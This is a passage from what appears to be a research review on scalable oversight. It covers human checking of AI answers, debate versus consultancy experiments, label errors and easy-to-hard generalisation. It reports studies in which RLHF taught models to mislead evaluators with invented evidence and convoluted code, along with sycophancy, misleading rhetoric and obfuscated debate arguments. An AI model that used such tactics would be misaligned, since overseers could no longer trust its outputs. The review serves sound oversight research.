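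In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to go along with it. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, combined the model's replies to several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work badly against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

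Half of the participants read model-written arguments for both options before the conversation began. This gave no significant advantage overall, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. That improvement comes from an exploratory analysis, so it justifies testing opposing arguments properly but does not prove that they work.

### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes of conversation is a weak check, and the participants could not consult any other source. The other experiment, by Recchia and colleagues, allowed a much more thorough check. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They recorded their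 screens as they worked.

Participants scored between 73% and 74%, no better than if they had approved every answer unread. At 20 minutes per question, the experiment took about 1,700 hours of research and $89,000 in basic pay. Offering the last 39 people a bonus of $15 per correct answer made no clear difference.

Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer. The suggestions did not help overall, and in the first round of the experiment the group that received them did slightly worse. They may have been too poor to help. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

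After researching the model's answers to find errors, people became more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them somewhat to tell the two apart.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support for its answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another looked up each of the suggested research questions, saw that the results agreed with the AI's answer, and accepted it.

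A small rise in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a labeller is 75% sure that an answer is right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, the probability that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79

They should be four points more confident, even on the questions where the answer is wrong. It is a mistake to treat a fruitless search as strong evidence when the searcher would probably have found nothing whether or not the answer was right. A lawyer who looks for an exception to a rule and finds none has learned much more than someone who doesn't know what such an exception would look like.

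Another ten people answered the same 48 questions with web search and no model. They averaged 73%, as high as the people who had GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 and 6 in the two groups that saw the model's answers. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%.

Only ten people took part, and the team did not assign them at random. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answers pulled everyone's score towards the model's own 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. The best performer got 43 questions right. GPT-4 got only 36 right, so that person must have correctly answered at least seven of the 12 questions it got wrong. A developer looking for the model's errors would learn more from this person working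 alone than from many people who had read the model's answer first.

### Help that lowers the catch rate

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to the supervision of real AI systems, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, and used a vote of three people as the human answer to each question.

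Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without the candidates and 61.7% with them, which suggests that they made no difference. Separating the questions by whether Sonnet was right when tested on its own shows otherwise:

| | Share of questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's candidates |
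|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The gain on questions that Sonnet got right almost exactly cancels the loss on those it got wrong. In a different form of help, Google's Gemini divided each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, leaving people to review them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, so a developer who compared only overall scores would have adopted this method, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

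These figures only approximate catch rates. Someone who rejected Sonnet's answer but then chose a different wrong one counts as a failure. On two of the eight question sets, the team scored a version of the model that could search the web, but the version that helped people could not, so people had not always seen the errors being counted. The team also ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that it assigned people at random, so some of the fall could come from differences between the groups.

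Dangerous plans give a more direct measure, because the right verdict is always to reject them. People rejected them 89.7% of the time when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's help. However, only 11 people judged this set unaided, so one or two unusually careful workers could account for much of the difference.

The candidate answers appeared in random order, and people could not see which one Sonnet preferred. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random among two or three candidates would have been right far more often. People can't have been following Sonnet's ranking, so presumably either the rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing or they tended to make the same mistake as the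 model.

This wastes correct answers, because on 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, well above either. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of making that choice automatically, mostly by comparing the person's confidence with the model's. On average, these methods did slightly worse than relying on whichever of the two was better overall.

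The form of the help seems to matter a good deal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the details false. For example, one article reports that feeding predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false version says that breeding success rose by 35%. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an AI-written explanation of why the answer was supposedly correct.

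Both shortcuts saved time. People with the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors. The explanation had this effect even though the articles took no expertise to understand.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found much the same when people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. People relied too much on an AI checker when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but not when they saw its search results and selected quotations instead. The researchers then sent people only the sentences about which the AI checker was least sure. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so dividing the work raised overall accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. Giving people evidence without a verdict raised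 it further, to 91.3%.

As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. Sending people only the cases where the model has low confidence also means that nobody checks its high-confidence errors.

### Physicians with a failing assistant

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with medical training would resist wrong suggestions. The 48 participants, all in Germany, were physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up 38% of the group. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings,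 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Following the advice every time would have given them 90% on the first ten, so they overruled the system too often there. On the last ten, all of the advice was wrong, and they overruled it too seldom, catching 58% of the errors when tossing a coin would have caught half.

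Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the advice, which is often recommended to keep people from relying too much on a machine, but it did not help. On the last ten recordings, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial classifications had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so their low score came from giving up correct judgements after seeing wrong advice.

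For the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. The mismatch itself could have made the task harder, but the initial classifications remained accurate on the same material.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Their trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A real fault would probably be less extreme than advice that is always wrong, and a physician at work would have other information about the patient.

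The physicians never learned which of their answers were right, which may explain much of the result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss two-option reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When the students saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the assistant. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When the students did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference in this case.

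Unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants, labellers on hard questions rarely see the correct answers. A developer could give them feedback by mixing in questions with known answers. But a model that is reliable on questions people have already settled may be much less reliable on the rest.

### Whether the labeller found the real error

A labeller can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, such as disliking its tone or objecting to a sound step. The rejection counts as correct, but it is weak evidence of how well the labeller would judge the next answer.

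The rate at which someone rejects right answers gives a rough idea of how common this is. Suppose a labeller finds the real error in a share d of wrong answers, and otherwise rejects answers for imaginary faults at a rate r, whether they are right or wrong. The catch rate c is then d + (1 − d) × r, and solving for d gives

d = (c − r) / (1 − r)

The labeller in the worked example has a catch rate of 40% and rejects 5% of right answers, so they find the real error about 37% of the time. A labeller with the same catch rate who rejects 35% of right answers finds it only about 8% of the time. For the 192 people who talked to GPT-3.5, the formula gives about 24%. That is close to the 21% of cases (40 out of 192) in which Recchia and colleagues saw signs of effective questioning in the transcripts. However, the formula assumes that people imagine faults as often in right answers as in wrong ones,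 which is only a guess.

Researchers can measure this directly if they know where the error is. *FindTheFlaws*, the collection that supplied the disputed GPQA labels, consists of five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Specialists either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. An experimenter can therefore ask a labeller what is wrong with a solution and compare the reply with the specialist's note.

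Researchers could use the same notes to test help that points out faults instead of offering answers. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they read AI-written criticisms of it. This result is much more encouraging than those for candidate answers and explanations, but summaries are easy to check against the original text. On a problem in surgery or contract law, a labeller might be unable to tell a sound criticism from an invented one. With the real error marked, researchers could count how often a criticism led people to it and how often it led them to reject a correct solution.

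## Judging between two opposing arguments

Debate may help a labeller who can't tell a sound criticism from an invented one, because the opposing adviser has a reason to reply to the criticism.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Suppose a solution to a physics problem has 30 steps, one of them false, and a non-expert judge has time to check only one. A judge who picked a step at random would find the error one time in 30. A rival agent that knows physics can point to the false step, and the judge then only has to decide whether that step is correct.

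Similarly, someone who can't tell which side is winning a chess position can watch two strong players finish the game and see who wins. Irving and colleagues make the comparison precise using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that may take an enormous amount of time to solve directly. Given only a single proposed answer and its proof, the same judge could settle only questions in the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku.

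The proposal works only if lies are harder to tell than to refute. If a false rebuttal sounds as convincing as a true one, reading the rebuttals doesn't help the judge decide which argument is right.

### Judges who could skim the story

The first tests on QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories, found no benefit from debate. For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for a right or wrong option in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. The 194 judges, who had 90 seconds per story, were more accurate when they saw the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not raise their accuracy further. Judges who said in a later survey that they had read the excerpts had scored higher than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

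The writers in that experiment worked independently, so nobody pointed out false steps. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals and gave the judges five minutes. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the excerpts alone, 72.8% with the arguments as well, and 72.2% with the rebuttals too. (They declined to answer about 7% or 8% of the time.) These differences were not significant, and neither were those in a version that rewarded judges more for declining when unsure.

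Both sides can write rebuttals. On the question about the alien ship, for example, the writer defending the wrong option called the honest argument deceptive.

### Judges who saw only quotations

The judges in both experiments could search the story themselves, so they needed the advisers less. Michael and colleagues showed their judges only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so each round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

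The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which.

Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 as the adviser, they did about the same in both formats, at 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at persuading judges of wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas dishonest human consultants misled them 40% of the time.

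Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy with human advisers is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent even though many shared participants. The team also introduced consultancy partway through the project, by which time the mix of participants had changed. But the judges' mistakes suggest a real difference between the methods. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which would be harder to do with a more skilled liar. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, which a more skilled debater could correct.

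Accuracy also flatters these judges a little. The team scored each of them by

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they extended the session. Someone who reports 50% at once and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the average consultancy judge was right about three times in four and would still have scored better by not listening. The charge for length explains much of this. Overconfidence explains some of the rest, because a judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance loses 4.3 points.

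Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found an advantage for debate with AI advisers too. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. On 47 QuALITY questions, 21 human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. When judges saw only a question and its two answers, they were right 60% of the time, but this was on a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

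Judges were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. A developer who used only the debate judgements made with at least 75% confidence would have kept 65% of all debate judgements, and 94% of those kept would have been right.

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is a good argument for training with debate, since RLHF already rewards a single adviser for being persuasive.

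It is less clear how much the arguments themselves contribute. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they also saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did at least as well without the arguments. Neither Michael's team nor Khan's showed human judges the quotations alone, so much of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from a rival quoting the passages that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

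### Comparing debate with an adviser who is usually right

The consultants in these experiments are assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes them is right only half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model is often deceptive. But a model in ordinary use chooses its own answer and is usually right, so believing it works much better. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) named the version in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

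The effect on the comparison can be large. Let a be the adviser's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the false positive rate. With two options, the judge's accuracy is

a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study accepted 40% of wrong answers from human consultants, and their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of right ones. At those rates, if the consultants had chosen their own answers and been right 90% of the time, the judges' accuracy would have been 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 85%. That is slightly better than the 84% they achieved with debate, but below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

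Debate still has the higher catch rate. Judges rejected the wrong answer in 84% of the human debates, but in only 60% of the consultancies that argued for it. The catch rate could be even lower in open consultancy, because a model that chooses its own answer will tend to choose a wrong one when it is plausible. Kenton and colleagues, who used AI judges, found the same conflict between overall accuracy and catch rate. Overall accuracy was somewhat higher with open consultancy, but judges accepted wrong answers less often with debate.

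Roger's version of open consultancy also trains the adviser, rewarding it based on how likely the judge thinks its answer is to be right. The adviser should then learn to choose the answer it can defend best. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, it will usually choose the right answer, even if the model has no general tendency to be honest. Recchia and colleagues agree that this training would make the baseline harder to beat, and note that oversight methods already struggle to beat the untrained version reliably.

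*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used another baseline, "double consultancy", with AI judges. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser sees the other's case, so any further gain from debate must come from the advisers' replies to each other. Recchia and colleagues describe double consultancy as the strongest baseline in that paper. Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment was similar but used human judges, as did the test in which Recchia's team showed people arguments for both answers.

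### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had views on the topic, unlike people judging a story they have never read. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave an initial verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. The debaters and the consultant could cite reference sources.

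Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about seven points but raised sceptics' by five, so the difference between the two methods was not significant for sceptics.

The consultancy judges were very trusting. Based on Rahman and colleagues' counts, they ended up agreeing with a correct consultant 84% of the time and with a wrong one 63% of the time. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer and met a wrong consultant kept their answer only 39.5% of the time. With judges like these, though, a consultant that chose its own answers would need to be right only about 70% of the time to match debate's overall accuracy.

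Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar science without hiding any document from the judge. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged one case. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group happened to start below chance, at 41.3%, and guessing again would have moved it towards 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing with much confidence. When another group read a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, also not significantly above chance.

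Combining several people's judgements helped more. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the case with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models less capable than the debaters. Most of the commercial models were right about 85% of the time or more before reading anything, presumably because they had learned the facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to abandon an existing belief.

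When the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, debate again affected the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. AI judges are therefore an unreliable substitute for people in these experiments, although much of the evidence on debate comes from them.

### When a quotation cannot settle the dispute

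Even an accurate textbook quotation may not settle a GPQA question. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with evidence the judge can verify, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a consistent alternative story. They also note that a strong model may contain knowledge that it cannot easily cite.

Few published debates on questions like GPQA's have used human non-experts as judges. The closest early work used physics puzzles that confuse most people but are easy for some experts. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes this research at OpenAI in 2019, which aimed to let non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts. Free-form debates worked poorly even with capable, motivated judges, because a dishonest debater could avoid awkward questions by calling them ambiguous.

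More structured rules helped with such evasions but left a deeper difficulty, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that is very hard to find. In the 30-step example, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong. The judge then sees a detailed argument from one side and only a denial from the other.

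*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports a more recent attempt to test judges who lack expertise. Five people who couldn't program had to say which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce. They could use a search engine but rarely did, and some searched for variable names, not realising that these were arbitrary labels. Across two small pilots, they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies.

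The researchers do not count this as evidence against debate, because the AI advisers argued very badly for wrong answers. One consultant stated that 14 is less than 5. Another defended a wrong output as part of the code's "metaphorical analysis". Testing whether debate protects people from a skilled deceiver requires a model that can argue well for wrong answers, but models trained to be honest and helpful often refused the role or switched sides.

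The table gives human judges' final accuracy in the experiments that compared debate with a consultant assigned to a side.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI advisers | The story | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 70.1% | 60.0% |
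| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the science | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| *NYU Code Debates*, both pilots | Programming | 80% | 95% |

Where debate helped, it always made judges about nine or ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. Accuracy with debate was much lower when judges lacked knowledge than when they lacked access to a story, although the questions, judges and advisers also differed, so this is not a clean comparison. Either 58% or 70% accuracy on two-option questions would leave a developer with many wrong labels.

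Experiments with AI judges suggest two conditions to check before using debate on a new kind of question. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Strong models would easily meet this condition with a non-expert judge on GPQA. The second condition, from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, is that the judge uses a criticism as a chance to verify something instead of just taking the critic's word.

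In the programming pilots, one judge worked through the computation step by step until they reached one of the two outputs themselves. Another believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. That consultant happened to be right, but one that repeated false evidence just as consistently would have been equally convincing.

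## How labellers' errors pass into the trained model

How much harm wrong labels do to a model trained on them depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors mostly average out. Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers and pick the worse one 20% of the time because their attention wanders. If five of them judge each pair independently, their majority choice is right about 94% of the time.

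Now suppose the labellers are wrong whenever the worse answer cites an invented source and right otherwise, and that 20% of pairs are like this. The error rate is still 20%, but a majority vote no longer helps because all the labellers make the same mistakes. The reward model learns that citations raise the score, so training produces more invented citations. If such pairs grow to 60% of the total, the error rate triples, although the labellers have not changed.

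Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared systematic and random labelling errors at the same label accuracy. They extracted a language model's internal representation of a set of science questions and trained simple classifiers on it. In one version, a classifier that could use only part of the representation produced the labels, and a "student" classifier with access to all of it learned from them. The student could reproduce every labelling mistake, and it ended up little more accurate than its labels. In another version, the researchers started with correct labels and flipped them at random until they were as inaccurate as the first classifier's. The student became much more accurate than these labels. When the researchers added random flips to the first classifier's labels, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones,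 so it finished with roughly that classifier's accuracy.

The same reasoning may explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if labellers prefer answers that accept a user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training can then make the model agree with false premises more often.

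### Training a model to win approval

Most of the checking experiments described so far measured how many of a finished model's errors people caught. Wen and colleagues measured this before and after training two models to win approval. Each model had 7 billion parameters. One solved programming problems, and the other answered QuALITY questions by picking one of two options and arguing for it.

The team trained the story model with RLHF in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate research. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

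The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, people checking programs had written only two or three simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), and almost as strongly as they did with each other (0.63).

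Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
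|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it missed.

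An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% one would expect from a coin flip between the two options. Let t be the share of right answers that evaluators approve and f the false positive rate. If half of the model's answers are right, the error rate is

0.5 + (f − t) / 2

Before training, evaluators approved right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, as implied by their error rate of 42.9%. After training, they approved wrong answers 17 points more often than right ones, so a developer would have learned more by reversing these later verdicts. Random carelessness could at worst have made the verdicts uninformative, so the errors after training must have been systematic.

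The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's outputs. Those judging stories used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. Before training, one argument began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that evaluators found convincing.

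The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which forced the students to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was clearly laid out and the error was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself, measured by the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the harm.

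### A dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result comes from faults in the experiment. They found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but never the story. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and its reward didn't depend on finding it, so it had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

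They then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before it answered. When they gave the full story to both this model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, however, so the fall in the original experiment also seems to depend on the older model or the way it answered.

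*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reproduces a reply in which the original team defends the set-up as realistic. The team says that popular training software often truncates long inputs, and that it withheld the story from the reward model to represent people with too little time to check a long text.

The second part of the reply is somewhat persuasive. A labeller who doesn't know the chemistry resembles a reward model that hasn't seen the story, since both must judge by how an argument sounds. But the model in this experiment hadn't seen the full story either, while scalable oversight is mainly about models with more knowledge than their supervisors. The most informative test would give the full story to the model and hide it from the reward model. Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both or to neither, so their results don't show whether a model with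 the full story learns to answer truthfully when the judge can't check. In the original team's control experiment, the model became more accurate even with truncated stories when the reward depended on the right answer, though some of that improvement may come from clues in the wording of the options.

The dispute affects the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result also comes from only ten evaluators and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

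Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from an RLHF experiment. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating, but in a simulated marketplace the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. It therefore seems likely that training on approval from fallible raters can make errors harder to catch, but a 24-point rise in the false positive rate should not be taken as typical.

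### Training only on questions people can label

Developers could avoid many of these errors by not asking people to label hard questions at all. They could train a model on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that it also does well on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase and colleagues measure how well this works with the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

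All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy of a model trained on easy questions, "Hard" is the accuracy of a model trained on correctly labelled hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy of a model given no training examples. If Easy is 58%, Hard is 60% and Unsupervised is 50%, the SGR is (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 80%, which means that training on easy questions produced 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones did.

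Hase and colleagues tested several open models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on school science, college science and mathematics, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They defined hardness by several measures, such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. In many of these tests, the model's only training was eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. The other methods used 160 questions.

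Such small amounts of data can hardly have taught the models college physics. Hase and colleagues think the models had already learned the relevant facts and skills from their original training text, and that the examples prompted them to apply these to questions of any difficulty. If so, the approach would help little with questions the model has not already learned to answer.

The team also compared easy and hard training data when both contained wrong labels, assuming that hard data had twice the error rate. For college-level questions, training on easy data gave better results once 10% of its labels and 20% of the hard data's labels were wrong. GPQA's experts disagreed with the gold label 35% of the time, or 26% after allowing for mistakes they recognised. Both rates are above 20%, and the non-experts' error rate, 66%, is far above it. By this standard, a developer would do better to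 collect easier questions than to label ones like GPQA's, even if experts were available.

The comparison is only approximate, because the threshold comes from one model and college questions that are easier than GPQA's. It also depends on both the size and the ratio of the two error rates. The assumption covers only how often labels are wrong. If labellers also make the same mistakes as each other on hard questions, as non-experts often seem to, hard labels would probably be worse than the simulation suggests.

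Very easy questions helped less. On college test questions, the SGR was 74% for models trained on eighth-grade questions (for pupils of about 13) and 57% for models trained on third-grade ones (for pupils of about 8). The SGR is a share of the accuracy gap between no training and training on hard questions, so if that gap were 10 points, accuracy would be 1.7 points lower with the third-grade questions.

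Other studies found less generalisation. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than they had without training, and sometimes did slightly worse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level at a time and found that the benefit was greatest at neighbouring levels. When the gap between training and test difficulty was large enough, training sometimes made models worse.

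The disagreement may be partly about what "easy" means. Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how often thousands of language models had answered them correctly, and this ranking had almost no relation to most human measures of difficulty. A set of questions that people find easy would then include many that models often get wrong, so training on it would cover most of the range of difficulty for models. The human definition is the relevant one for supervision, because it determines which questions people can label. The difference in definitions can't be the whole explanation, though, since Hase and colleagues also got good results with a measure based on models.

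A few easy examples may be enough to draw out abilities a model already has, but not to teach it to solve harder problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used reinforcement learning on problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. Models trained on levels 4 and 5 did better at every level than those trained on levels 1 to 3. Avoiding hard questions would protect a developer from bad labels, but it might also make the model less capable.

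### Weak models as stand-ins for human labellers

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, kept the hard questions and the bad labels, and asked how far a strong model could surpass its supervisor. Since no model in 2023 was far beyond human experts, they used a small language model in place of the human labeller. The procedure has three steps:

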